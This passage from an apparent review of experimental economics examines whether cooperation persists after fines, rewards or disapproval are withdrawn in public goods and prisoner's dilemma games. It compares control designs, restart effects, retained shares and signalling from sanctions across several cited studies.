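Gächter and colleagues explain rule-following by four motives: respect for the rule itself, incentives, expectations about what others do and approve of, and concern for people a violation would affect. In their task, breaking the rule affects no one else, and participants have an incentive to break it. Expectations remain a possible motive, even for someone acting alone. In a separate group of spectators, nearly 80 percent rated waiting as very socially appropriate, and the median guess was that 60 percent of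 people would wait. In further experiments, adding penalties for violations or consequences for other people raised compliance, but most of those who complied would have done so anyway.

This supports the case for persistence by showing that people can cooperate without a penalty if they still recognize a rule. But it also weakens the inference from persistence to habit. If 60 percent of people obey an instruction they have only just read, people may keep complying after a fine ends only because they remember the instruction, not because the fine made compliance a habit. A control group that receives the same instruction but never faces the fine would distinguish the two explanations.

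On this view, the wording used to withdraw sanctions also matters. Fehr and Gächter never told participants how much they ought to contribute, so no rule remained when they ended punishment. The supervisor's email in the translation experiment by Chen and colleagues did contain a request of this kind, and nobody withdrew it.

### How long the change lasts

The main objection to reading these results as internalization is that the researchers measured behaviour minutes after the first stage, and usually only once per game. A person who has spent half an hour cooperating might do so once more out of momentum, or because the experimenters seem to want it. Stagnaro and colleagues changed the game, which at least rules out that people were pressing the same button as before. Peysakhovich and Rand also found no sign that the long games had improved people's mood. Neither check can show whether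 the effect would have lasted ten more rounds, let alone until the next day.

Experiments that continue the game after sanctions are removed give mixed results. Stagnaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakashima, Halali and Halevy in which bystanders could pay to reward cooperators and penalize defectors. When bystanders could do so only in the first half of the game, the extra cooperation carried over into the second. Stagnaro and colleagues also report that an incentive scheme tested by Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues had a positive effect in the first rounds after it ended, followed by a fairly quick decline. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite the same experiment as evidence of lasting harm. Both descriptions could be right if contributions after the scheme ended were at first higher than those of people who had never experienced it, and later lower.

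Mekvabishvili (2021), in *Can Formal Institutions Lead to the Spillover Effect of Cooperation?*, tested the habit argument in Georgia with 121 participants, most of them students. The sanction was much stronger than the one used by Stagnaro and colleagues. The computer had a 90 percent chance of inspecting a player and, if it found that the player had held anything back, a 90 percent chance of imposing a fine. Under this sanction, players gave 18.5 of 20 tokens on average. In ten further rounds without the fine, they gave 8.8, while a control group that had never faced it gave 14.1.

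Past punishment seems to have done serious harm here, but the control group played only ten rounds, so the comparison can't separate the effect of punishment from that of experience. Fehr and Gächter's comparison had the same problem. The control group was also unusually generous, and its contributions hardly declined until the last round. A longer control phase might have narrowed the gap, though the control group's contributions would have had to fall by more than 5 tokens to close it. The result doesn't support the idea that stronger enforcement builds a stronger habit.

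Habits can also weaken quickly when they stop being useful. *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* reports a study in which people visited a laboratory twice and each time decided how much money to share with anonymous strangers and donate to charity. Nobody thanked them for generosity or criticized them for keeping the money. They gave less on the second visit. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people bring habits of generosity from everyday life and then learn that generosity brings no reward in the laboratory. They acknowledge that participants may instead have thought more carefully the second time.

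If a single visit can erode habits built up over a lifetime, a habit formed in ten rounds of a game is unlikely to last long without some continuing support, which a stated rule may provide. Gächter and colleagues describe a study by other researchers in which the same people did a ball-sorting task twice, a month apart. Participants followed the task's rule 60.8 percent of the time in one session and 62.2 percent in the other. The instructions stated the rule both times, but nobody enforced it.

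## Which comparison shows whether cooperation persisted

Much of the disagreement between the three views comes from how researchers designed their experiments. Several of the experiments described so far lacked a never-sanctioned control group, or had one that stopped playing before the removal phase began. Even when the control group plays to the end, the answer can depend on whether it had the same pause in the game, whether the sanction came first, and whether players knew when the game would end.

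### A preregistered test of a fine

Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) predicted that people would contribute less after a fine ended than a control group that had never faced one. They preregistered the test, recording the hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they began. The participants were 200 students at a private university in Japan, who played online in fixed groups of four. Each had 20 points a round, and each point they contributed left them half a point worse off.

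In the first five rounds, some groups faced a fine of 12 points for anyone who contributed fewer than 10. As in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a selfish player would give exactly the minimum. The experimenters then told these groups that there would be no more fines, and all groups played another five rounds.

| Average contribution (out of 20) | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
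| Fined in rounds 1–5 | 14.12 | 7.67 |
| Never fined | 8.51 | 5.72 |

The formerly fined groups were predicted to give less than the control groups. They gave 1.95 points more, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Mizuno and Shimizu conclude that the fine did no detectable harm and that cooperation did not last after the fine ended.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Their 95 percent confidence interval, converted into points, runs from about 0.5 points lower after the fine to 4.5 points higher. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, formerly sanctioned groups fell 1.48 points short on a 10-point scale, equivalent to about 3 points here, and the interval excludes harm of that size. But it doesn't exclude strong persistence, since a difference of 4.5 points would mean that four fifths of the fine's effect had persisted.

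The supplement to *Exploring Undermining Cooperation Effect of Punishment in Social Dilemma Contexts* contains the results for each round. The gap between the groups was 0.28 standard deviations in round 6 and 0.46 in round 10, the only one of the five rounds after the fine in which the confidence interval excluded zero. If the formerly fined groups gave more only because they were still optimistic about their partners, the gap should have narrowed as they saw what their partners now gave. The evidence is weak, but it shows no sign of narrowing.

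### Whether the sanction comes first

In an earlier preregistered experiment, Mizuno and Shimizu found no evidence that a temporary fine reduced cooperation. Participants played five rounds without the fine, five with it and five more without it. After the fine ended, contributions were about the same as in the control group.

Mizuno and Shimizu suspected that opening rounds without a fine had protected trust. Participants had seen one another contribute when nobody could be fined, could attribute this to kindness, and so had reason to expect more of it later. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the sanction was there from round 1, so participants never had that chance. Mizuno and Shimizu therefore put the fine first in the 200-student experiment, expecting the harm to trust to appear. It didn't, which counts against their explanation, at least for this kind of fine. The gift-exchange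 experiment by Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein fits the explanation better, since the shortfall among people who changed partners was twice as large when incentives came first.

The order of phases can also change how well a sanction works while it is in force. In an international study, Herrmann and colleagues had students in Istanbul play ten rounds without peer punishment, then ten with it. Contributions averaged 5.4 tokens without punishment and 7.1 with it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2023), in *The Seeds of Success*, recruited students at the same university but had each group play either with or without punishment. Groups with punishment gave 10.9 tokens, compared with 6.1 for those without it (p = 0.019).

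Gürdal and colleagues attribute this to the discouraging effect of ten rounds without sanctions. In the earlier study, students gave 6.5 tokens at the start of the punishment phase, whereas those who started with punishment gave 9.1. The two studies appeared 15 years apart, so they may have differed in other ways too. Opening rounds without sanctions measure how cooperative each group was to begin with, but if their explanation is right, these rounds may also weaken the effect of the sanctions that follow, leaving less of it to persist.

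### Four incentives, withdrawn after 15 rounds

Cooperation appeared to persist most strongly in a Strasbourg experiment by Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), reported in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*. They put 200 people into fixed groups of four for 30 rounds of the standard game. Ten groups played all 30 rounds without incentives. In the other 40 groups, members could react to one another's contributions in the first 15 rounds only, and everyone knew this from the start.

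Each of these groups had one of four incentives. Under monetary punishment, a player could spend 0.25 tokens to take one token away from another player. Under monetary reward, a player could spend 0.25 tokens to give another player one token. Under the other two incentives, players could send points expressing either disapproval or approval, which cost nothing and did not affect earnings. The table shows average contributions in tokens out of 20.

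| | Rounds 1–15 (incentive) | Rounds 16–30 (no incentive) | Of which rounds 16–20 | Of which rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary punishment | 15.1 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| Expressed approval | 15.1 | 8.2 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| Monetary reward | 12.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Disapproval | 12.9 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Baseline, no incentive | 7.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

All four kinds of group gave significantly more than the baseline over the last 15 rounds, although the difference for disapproval was clear only in the first five of those rounds.

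Lefebvre and Stenger contradict themselves about which incentive lasted best. They write in the abstract that rewards have much stronger persistent effects than sanctions, but in their second main result they rank monetary punishment above every other incentive. The averages support the second ranking on both level and durability. Between rounds 16–20 and rounds 26–30, the lead over the baseline shrank from 6.9 tokens to 5.4 after monetary punishment, but from 6.0 to 2.7 after monetary reward and from 7.4 to 3.0 after approval. Rewards do better than sanctions as a group only because the effect of disapproval, the other sanction, faded so much.

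None of these rankings is reliable. If groups in Strasbourg varied as much as those in Japan, two incentives tested on ten groups each would have to differ by about 4 tokens to be distinguishable from chance. The three best incentives differ by at most 1.4 tokens.

Lefebvre and Stenger attribute the effect of rewards to delayed reciprocity, because people who had received many reward points gave more after the rewards ended. People who had received many punishment points gave less, which Lefebvre and Stenger interpret as an attempt to win back lost money. But the same pattern would appear if people kept contributing as they had before, because high contributors receive more rewards and low contributors receive more punishment. When Lefebvre and Stenger controlled for earlier contributions, low contributors who had received more monetary punishment gave more afterwards, not less.

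### A fresh start can look like persistence

Ending a sanction usually means stopping the game and explaining new rules, and restarting a game is enough to raise contributions. *Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni 1988) used a restart to study whether contributions decline because players learn that free riding pays. After ten rounds, Andreoni told participants that they would begin again. Players who had learned that free riding pays shouldn't have forgotten it during a pause, yet contributions went back up. He stopped after three more rounds because he ran out of money, but Croson later ran a full ten rounds after a surprise restart (Andreoni and Croson 2008, *Partners versus Strangers*). In both experiments, the rebound was much larger when people stayed with the same partners, as they do in most removal experiments.

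People may contribute again after a restart because they hope their partners will do the same. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* instead attributes the rebound to self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. Under either explanation, contributions can rebound without any habit or norm left over from a sanction.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Among the borrower groups in Sierra Leone that Sabin and colleagues studied, on-time payments rebounded by an average of 4.2 percentage points at the start of a new loan. Membership and terms hardly changed, but staff reminded borrowers of their duties at each restart, which may explain part of the rebound. With each new loan, the rebound was larger and the decline that followed was faster.

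In Strasbourg, the baseline groups played 30 rounds without a break, so they had no fresh start in round 16. Lefebvre and Stenger therefore compared the removal phase with the baseline's first 15 rounds, and most of the apparent persistence disappeared. Contributions after monetary punishment, monetary reward and approval did not differ significantly from those of people new to the game, and contributions after disapproval were lower.

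If the baseline groups had also stopped after round 15 and then given exactly what they gave the first time, an average of 7.3 tokens, the retained share for monetary punishment would drop from 0.76 to 0.21. The share would be 0.12 for approval, 0.04 for monetary reward and −0.39 for disapproval, and the negative value would count as harm.

A complete reset is an extreme assumption, but perhaps not an implausible one. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) describes an experiment in New Zealand in which control groups played ten rounds, stopped, and resumed with no new instructions. They had known about the break from the beginning. Judging by their earnings, fixed groups contributed 44 percent of their tokens in the first round after the break, close to the 49 percent people typically contribute in the first round of a new game.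 By the tenth round after the break, they were contributing 10 percent.

In the Strasbourg experiment, only monetary punishment may have had a lasting effect beyond that of restarting the game. In the last five rounds, the formerly punished groups gave 7.4 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the baseline groups at the same point in their first 15 rounds. Groups that had previously used reward or approval gave 4.7 and 5.0 tokens, respectively, close to what a restart alone would produce.

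In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) partly addressed the problem by using two kinds of control group. One played 20 rounds straight through, and the other played ten, then learned that there would be ten more. Contributions fell significantly in the second half of the uninterrupted game, but not after the surprise restart.

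This experiment, with 168 students in Valencia, used the threat of exclusion as an incentive. Groups knew that the third of them with the lowest earnings after ten rounds would be excluded from the next ten and receive only their endowment. Contributions rose to 92 percent of the endowment, compared with 35 percent in the control groups. In the next ten rounds, without the threat, the remaining groups still averaged 62 percent, compared with 25 percent in the control groups, but their contributions fell from 85 percent at the start of those rounds to 28 percent at the end.

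A restart can't easily explain this lead, since some control groups also had one. But the formerly threatened groups had lost their lowest-earning third, while the control groups had kept theirs. Eckel and colleagues could have reduced this bias by comparing the remaining members with the top-earning two thirds of control group members.

### Retained shares side by side

None of these studies reports a retained share, so the values below are calculated from their published averages. Contributions are in points or tokens out of 20, except in Eckel and colleagues (percentages of the endowment) and Chen and colleagues (hours out of ten).

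| Experiment | During: incentive / control | After: incentive / control | Retained share | Did the control group pause too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre and Stenger, monetary reward | 12.8 / 7.3 | 7.5 / 3.0 | 0.82 | No |
| Lefebvre and Stenger, monetary punishment | 15.1 / 7.3 | 8.9 / 3.0 | 0.76 | No |
| Lefebvre and Stenger, approval | 15.1 / 7.3 | 8.2 / 3.0 | 0.67 | No |
| Eckel and colleagues, threat of exclusion | 92 / 35 | 62 / 25 | 0.65 | Some groups |
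| Lefebvre and Stenger, disapproval | 12.9 / 7.3 | 5.1 / 3.0 | 0.38 | No |
| Mizuno and Shimizu, fine | 14.12 / 8.51 | 7.67 / 5.72 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment, fine or bonus | 6.04 / 4.58 | 3.07 / 3.03 | 0.03 | Yes, between weeks |

Monetary reward ranks above monetary punishment here because more of its original effect survived, as a share, even though people gave more after punishment. Rewards had raised giving by less to begin with, so the smaller increase that remained was a larger share of the original increase. A researcher asking how well an effect survives would use this share, but a policymaker who cares about how much people give would compare the amounts given.

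The three highest retained shares all come from the experiment whose control group never paused. In the experiments where everyone paused, the retained share was about a third or close to zero. The experiments also differed in country, incentive and length, so the pause may not be the only reason for this gap, but its effect is large enough to produce a gap of this size.

Even the result from the fine experiment in Japan may partly reflect a restart effect. Both the fined groups and the control groups paused after round 5 and estimated what others would contribute next. The fined groups then heard that the rules had changed, which sounds much more like a new beginning than the control groups' message that the same task would continue.

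### Floors, end dates and the number of groups

Lefebvre and Stenger found no backfiring, but their baseline groups gave only 2 tokens in the last five rounds, so contributions after sanctions were withdrawn could not have fallen much below the baseline.

Mizuno and Shimizu consider whether the same floor hid harm in their experiment. They reject the strict version of this idea because their control groups still gave 5.72 points, so groups that had lost sanctions could have given less. But they think the control groups may have been too uncooperative for harm to appear. Their control groups gave 28 percent of the endowment after the break, compared with 53 percent in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues and about 70 percent in Mekvabishvili's experiment, which also seemed to show serious harm.

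Either sanctions damage cooperation only where it is high, or they only look harmful when compared with generous control groups. Mizuno and Shimizu suggest telling all groups at the start that cooperation is beneficial, which would raise contributions in both conditions and make any harm easier to detect.

The comparison is also distorted when participants know when the game will end. *Reverberation effect of communication in a public goods game* notes that contributions fall sharply in the last rounds. This brings all groups' contributions closer to zero. Participants in Strasbourg and Valencia knew which round would be the last, so a lead that shrinks near the end doesn't show that a habit of cooperating was fading. Mizuno and Shimizu kept the number of rounds secret, and the lead in their experiment did not shrink.

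However, hiding the end may also affect behavior before the last few rounds. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* describes the evidence as mixed and cites trust games where a known end made no difference early on but reduced trust later. When Lefebvre and Stenger tested monetary rewards with an uncertain end, contributions were lower than with a known end, both with the reward and without it, and the lead over the baseline after removal was no longer significant. Only 20 people took part in this version, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the lead disappeared.

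The number of groups limits what all of these experiments can detect. People in the same group react to one another and end up giving similar amounts. Mizuno and Shimizu estimated from their earlier data that 87 percent of the variation in contributions was between groups. With that share, 200 people in groups of four provide about as much information as 55 people acting independently. They would have needed about 165 groups (660 people), instead of 50, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the 1.95 points they observed.

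### Separating persistence from a restart

An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the sanction and the pause independently.

| | Play continues without a pause | Pause after round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction in rounds 1–15 | A | B |
| Never sanctioned | C | D |

In condition A, participants would read on the screen that punishment is no longer available, and the next round would begin at once. In condition D, the experimenters would pause the game and announce a change that doesn't affect payoffs, such as a new screen layout, so that participants in both paused conditions hear about a change.

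If each letter stands for average contributions after round 15, the restart effect is D − C, and persistence is B − D among groups that paused and A − C among those that didn't. Lefebvre and Stenger in effect measured B − C, which is the sum of persistence and the restart effect:

$$B - C = (B - D) + (D - C)$$

If only the restart matters, B and D should be equal, and so should A and C. About 165 groups would be enough to detect persistence of 1.95 points averaged over the two columns, if groups vary as much as they did in Japan. Testing whether a pause affects people differently when they have lived under a sanction would require roughly four times as many groups to detect a difference of the same size.

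The removal phase would have to last at least 15 rounds and end at random, so that no group could predict the last round. Asking players before round 1 and again after round 15 what they expect from others would show how much of any lead comes from optimism.

Researchers could test this further by adding a second pause late in the removal phase. By then, participants would have had many rounds to learn what free riding earns and how their partners behave without a sanction. If the formerly sanctioned groups still rebounded to a higher level than the control groups, a habit or norm would explain the difference much better than unfinished learning.

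## Whether sanctions hide or reveal other people's willingness to cooperate

People see more cooperation when there is a fine, and someone who has met many cooperative partners may be kinder to the next one even after the fine ends. But according to the attribution argument, people learn less from each cooperative act than they would without the fine, because the partner may have cooperated only to avoid it. The questionnaires measured lower trust after sanctions, but couldn't measure how much of the distrust came from not knowing why others had cooperated.

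### What one partner's choice reveals

Suppose a player joins a large group and thinks that either 70 percent or 30 percent of its members are willing cooperators, with each equally likely. The player's best estimate of the share is therefore 50 percent. Without a fine, willing cooperators cooperate 80 percent of the time and everyone else 20 percent. With a fine, willing cooperators always cooperate and everyone else does so 60 percent of the time.

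Without a fine, people cooperate 62 percent of the time in the cooperative group (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 38 percent in the other. If the player's first partner cooperates, the chance that the group is cooperative rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.62}{0.5 \times 0.62 + 0.5 \times 0.38} = 0.62$$

and the estimated share of willing cooperators rises to 0.62 × 70 + 0.38 × 30 = 54.8 percent. With a fine, the two rates of cooperation are 88 and 72 percent, and the same calculation gives 52 percent.

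| Estimated share of willing cooperators | Without a fine | With a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting anyone | 50% | 50% |
| After one partner cooperates | 54.8% | 52% |
| After one partner defects | 45.2% | 42% |

When a partner cooperates, people raise their estimate of others' willingness to cooperate by less than half as much with a fine in place as without one. They lower it more when a partner defects under the fine, because the penalty did not deter that partner.

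These two changes cancel out on average, because under the fine the player has an 80 percent chance of raising the estimate by 2 points and a 20 percent chance of lowering it by 8. So before knowing what the group is like, a rational player can't expect a fine to make them more or less trusting. The fine matters because the group turns out better or worse than expected. It delays players from learning that a group is cooperative, and it can also delay them from learning that a group is uncooperative, which would keep them optimistic for a while after the fine ends.

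A fine can also help people learn faster whether others are willing to cooperate. Suppose willing cooperators cooperate 30 percent of the time without a fine and everyone else 10 percent, but the fine raises these figures to 90 and 40 percent. Without the fine, both types usually defect, so a player learns little from meeting a defector. With the fine, defection is a good sign that someone is unwilling. If the group is in fact uncooperative, one encounter lowers the player's belief that it is cooperative from 50 percent to an average of 47.8 percent with the fine, but only to 49.5 percent without it. People learn most from a fine that willing cooperators obey and others ignore, and they learn nothing from one that everyone obeys.

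### Random fines and changing partners

*Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2018) gave each participant a different history of fines and partners. In most of the experiments described so far, everyone in a group faced the same sanction, which makes it hard to separate the effect of having been fined from that of having met cooperative people.

The experiment had 46 participants, mostly students, at the École Polytechnique near Paris. They played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, called matches. Each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another with the same partner, and the computer drew a new partner after each match. Players each earned 40 tokens a round if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 12.

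Before each match, the computer decided at random, with equal odds, whether to fine players 10 tokens each time they defected. The fine changed which strategy earned the most. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects, always cooperating earns 160 tokens per match on average, while always defecting earns 165 without the fine and 125 with it.

Galbiati and colleagues analyzed each player's first choice in every match after the thirteenth, by which time they assumed that people had learned what the others were like. People cooperated more if their previous match had carried a fine. In matches without a fine, the cooperation rate was 17 percent after a match with a fine and 14 percent after a match without one. In matches with a fine, the rates were 52 and 41 percent. After statistical adjustments, a fine in the previous match raised cooperation by 5.4 percentage points,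 compared with 36 for a current fine. This gives a retained share of roughly 0.15 one match after the fine ends.

Almost all of this 5.4-point effect seems to come from how people's previous partners behaved. Someone whose previous partner had cooperated was 12.9 points more likely to cooperate with the next one. Once Galbiati and colleagues took this into account, the direct effect of the past fine shrank to 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. A fine raised a partner's cooperation by 36 points, and multiplying that by 0.129 gives 4.6 of the 5.4 points.

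Galbiati and colleagues explain the pattern by indirect reciprocity, the tendency of people who have been treated well to treat somebody else well. A single fine could then set off a chain of cooperation among people who never faced it. Cooperation by partners from two and three matches earlier also added 10.9 and 3.9 points, respectively. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that each extra cooperative act leads to about 0.27 more over the next three matches. Those acts lead to others, bringing the total to about 0.38, so the later benefits of a fine would be worth a little over a third of its immediate effect. They call this a snowball effect, but on these estimates each round of added cooperation is smaller than the one before.

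Their most direct evidence for the chain is weaker than it looks. Participants cooperated 5.6 points more if their previous partner had faced a fine in the match before that. But the fine should have raised that partner's cooperation by only about 5.4 points, so the chain would explain only 0.7 points (0.129 × 5.4), an eighth of the reported effect. The effect should also have disappeared once the analysis included whether the partner cooperated, but it fell only to 4.4 points. The estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it may be too high by chance.

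The experiment also had only three sessions, each with 12 to 18 people who played about 20 matches, so participants must have met some partners more than once. One person's cooperation could have spread through a session and affected how later partners treated that person. Three sessions are also too few to measure reliably how much results vary between sessions.

### The opposite result in early matches

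*Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (2024), by the same three economists, reanalyzes these data with the early matches included. Up to the seventh match, people cooperated less after a match with a fine than after one without. When the current match had a fine, they cooperated 38 percent of the time if the previous match also had one and 54 percent if it did not. When the current match had no fine, the figures were 23 and 25 percent.

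This reversal is less certain than it looks from the raw averages. In *Spillovers, Persistence and Learning* (2017), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet estimated that a past fine lowered cooperation in early matches by 5.5 points after adjustments, but the standard error was 4.2, so the difference could be due to chance.

The evidence that people discount cooperation under a fine is stronger. Galbiati and colleagues counted what kinds of partner each participant had met in the previous five matches. Compared with meeting one partner who defected without a fine, meeting one who cooperated without a fine raised the participant's chance of cooperating by about 10 percentage points. Meeting one who cooperated under a fine raised it by about 5 points, and meeting one who defected under a fine lowered it by about 3. This ranking matches the invented example,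 and their theoretical model also predicts it.

Meeting a cooperative partner could make people more cooperative through reciprocity as well as learning. To separate the two, Galbiati and colleagues reasoned that gratitude fades, while information is equally useful whether it came one match ago or three. Their estimates hardly changed when they controlled for the most recent match.

However, more than half of the 599 decisions behind these estimates come from after the thirteenth match, when the 2018 analysis assumes that learning is over. A second method, which measured learning only in early matches, gave results that didn't fully fit the model either. Once the method allowed for reciprocity, people seemed to take cooperation under a fine as a worse sign about the group than defection without one, which is impossible in the model.

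### How a past fine can both raise and lower cooperation

The 2017 analysis compares early and late matches. The table shows how often people cooperated in their next match, depending on what their previous partner had done.

| Previous partner | Early matches (up to the 7th) | Late matches (after the 13th) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated without a fine | 69% | 46% |
| Cooperated under a fine | 49% | 47% |
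| Defected without a fine | 28% | 25% |
| Defected under a fine | 15% | 20% |

In early matches, a partner's cooperation increased a participant's later cooperation much less if there had been a fine, and a partner's defection reduced it more. In late matches, it no longer mattered why a partner had cooperated.

These figures are enough to produce both results. In early matches, people cooperated about 46 percent of the time with a fine and 24 percent without. The expected rate of cooperation after a match with a fine is 0.46 × 49 + 0.54 × 15, or 31 percent. After a match without one, it is 0.24 × 69 + 0.76 × 28, or 38 percent. The fine nearly doubled the chance of meeting a cooperative partner, but it also made people less likely to cooperate after meeting either kind of partner, and this second effect was larger. In late matches, with cooperation rates of about 47 and 16 percent, the same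 calculation gives 33 percent after a fine and 28 percent without one.

Galbiati and colleagues argue that the early result arose because the group was less cooperative than people had expected. Between the first and thirteenth matches, cooperation fell from 69 to 41 percent with a fine and from 15 to 11 percent without one. With fines, people would have learned sooner how uncooperative the group was, as in the second invented example, where cooperation was also rare without a fine.

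On this account, a past fine should do most harm in new groups whose members are more willing to cooperate than they realize, and in new groups whose members are less willing and openly defy the fine. In both cases, people who had no fine think better of the group than people who had one. A past fine should help once people know each other well, because only reciprocity is then left. It should also help for a while in an uncooperative group if the fine was severe enough to make everyone comply. This may be why, in the experiment by Engl and colleagues, students who had lived under a rule stayed more optimistic about others than the control groups did.

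The distinction between learning and reciprocity in late matches is less clear than Galbiati and colleagues suggest. People never finish learning if they revise their expectations as strongly as Fischbacher and Gächter's participants did. If they also overlook the fine's influence on others' cooperation, they will cooperate more after a fine because they expect others to cooperate more, not because they are reciprocating. Galbiati and colleagues inferred beliefs from behavior, so their results can't rule out this explanation.

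### When an authority chooses the sanction

Participants in these matches knew that the computer imposed fines at random, so they had no reason to see a fine as a sign that others in the group were unwilling to cooperate. They might have seen it that way if an authority had chosen to impose the fine.

Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2011, *Sanctions that Signal*) tested this with 243 participants in Siena. In each group of three, two players each chose an effort level from 110 to 170 and earned the lower of the two efforts minus 0.85 times their own. The third player, the principal, earned a quarter of the lower effort. An extra unit of effort paid only if the partner was working harder, so a player who cared only about money needed to be at least 85 percent sure of that to raise their effort.

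The groups played two rounds, and only the principal learned the outcome of the first. In some groups, the experimenters then imposed a sanction of half a token for each unit of effort below 170, which lowered the certainty a player needed from 85 percent to 35 percent. In others, the principal could introduce the same sanction for 4 tokens. A third set of groups played the second round without a sanction.

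When the experimenters imposed a sanction, players made more effort and expected slightly more from their partners. When the principal chose the sanction, it worked about as well on players who had made little effort in the first round, since they could assume it was aimed at them. But players who had made more effort had reason to think their partner was the problem. The chosen sanction raised their effort significantly less than the imposed one did, and its effect was indistinguishable from that of no sanction. The samples were small, and while the working paper described the effect on these players as eliminated, the published version, *Sanctions that signal* (2013), describes it as significantly reduced.

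Players might instead have resented the principal for choosing to sanction them. Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele think this is unlikely, because the principal earned more only when the players did well. Players who made little effort also lost more from the sanction, but they did not rebel against it.

The players seem to have drawn a conclusion that the facts didn't support. Principals introduced the sanction in 29 of 49 groups. Before they did, the lower effort had averaged 135 in those groups and 138 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). A sanction can therefore make people suspicious of one another even when nobody has behaved unusually badly.

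The sanction stayed in place for the whole second round, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after removal. The incentives suggest that the harm could be greater then, because a player who had become pessimistic would again need to be 85 percent sure that the partner would cooperate. On the other hand, people might take an authority's decision to end a sanction as good news about others' willingness to cooperate. *The Signaling Power of Sanctions in Social Dilemmas* (van der Weele, 2012) makes a related theoretical argument about sanctions still in force: authorities who know how many people are selfish may keep penalties low to show that there are few. Most removal experiments leave out both kinds of signal, because the experimenter decides in advance when the sanction starts and stops.

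### What longer exposure could show

Participants in Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet's experiment faced fines in only about half their matches, so they regularly saw how people behaved without fines. If every match had carried a fine and nearly everyone had cooperated, participants might have known as little about one another after 20 matches as at the start. We therefore can't infer from the positive late result what happens after a long period of enforcement.

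An experiment could have some people face a severe fine for 5 matches and others for 20, then have both groups play 20 more matches without it. Control groups would play the same number of matches but never face the fine. If only reciprocity matters, the formerly fined groups should cooperate more than the controls for a few matches, by about the same amount whether the fine lasted 5 matches or 20. If cooperation becomes a habit, the effect should be stronger after 20. If the fine mainly hides how willing others are to cooperate, people should behave like newcomers when it ends, however long it lasted, and then gradually move toward the control group's level. The fine would then seem to have a temporary benefit in an uncooperative group and do temporary harm in a cooperative one, so researchers would need to test both.

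Experimenters could also vary the information directly. Before each match, every player would choose whether to cooperate if there is a fine and whether to cooperate if there isn't. The computer would then apply the fine, so only the first choice would count. After the match, players in half the sessions would see both of their partner's choices, while the rest would see only the one that counted. Everyone would face the same fine, but only the first group would learn who was willing to cooperate without it. Any difference between the groups after the fine ended would come from what players had learned about one another. Regularly asking players what they expected from their next partner would help to confirm this. Because cooperation spreads within a session, each session counts as roughly one observation, so the experiment would need dozens of sessions.

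## Whether the kind of sanction, a vote or an explanation changes what remains

Players may contribute as much to avoid their partners' disapproval as to avoid a fine, but their reasons differ, and this could affect whether they keep contributing once the sanction ends. The effect of a rule might also last longer if the group chose it than if somebody imposed it. When an authority explains why it is lifting a sanction, people may draw a different conclusion about one another than when the sanction ends without explanation.

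### Fines and disapproval

Nelissen and Mulder (2012), in *What makes a sanction "stick"?*, predicted that more cooperation would remain after disapproval was withdrawn than after a fine was withdrawn. Both the crowding-out and loss-of-trust arguments support this prediction, because a fine makes players more likely to treat contributing as a business decision and to attribute a partner's contribution to the fine.

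In one experiment, 84 students played in groups of four, and each student received 4 euros a round. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.5 and split the total equally among the group's members. In some groups, players could fine one another 1 euro at no cost to themselves. In others, they could only click a button to express disapproval, and control groups could do neither.

After six rounds, the sanctioned groups saw an error message about a program crash. The experimenter restarted the program and explained that, because of a malfunction, players could no longer sanction one another. Nelissen and Mulder staged the crash because ending a sanction without a reason might suggest that low contributions were now acceptable.

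The table shows average contributions in euros out of 4. The retained shares and the averages for the final three rounds are calculated from the published figures.

| | Rounds 1–6 (sanction) | Final three rounds (no sanction) | Last round | Retained share, final three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 3.18 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Disapproval | 2.55 | 1.90 | 1.56 | 0.83 |
| Never sanctioned | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.54 | – |

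Fines raised contributions more than disapproval did while the sanctions lasted, but contributions fell by 1.73 euros once fines were withdrawn, compared with 0.65 euros after disapproval (p = 0.002). In the last round, players who had faced disapproval gave about twice as much as those who had faced fines (p = 0.04). Players had used the two sanctions about equally often, so the amount of sanctioning doesn't explain the difference.

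These p-values are too low because the calculation treats the 84 students as independent, when there were only seven groups of each kind. If behavior within groups was as closely correlated as in Mizuno and Shimizu's data, the difference between the two drops would be about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Only the sanctioned groups were interrupted by a crash, so part of their lead over the control groups may be a restart effect. This is less of a problem when comparing fines with disapproval, since the groups under both sanctions had the same interruption.

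In other experiments, the effect of disapproval faded considerably. Contributions collapsed after disapproval ended in the experiment by Masclet and colleagues, and it had the smallest lasting effect of the four incentives that Lefebvre and Stenger tested. Nelissen and Mulder give two reasons why their result differs from that of Masclet and colleagues. One is the crash, and the other is that their players had the sanction from round 1, so they never settled into a lower level of contributions to fall back to. But Lefebvre and Stenger's players also had the sanction from round 1, which makes the second reason less convincing.

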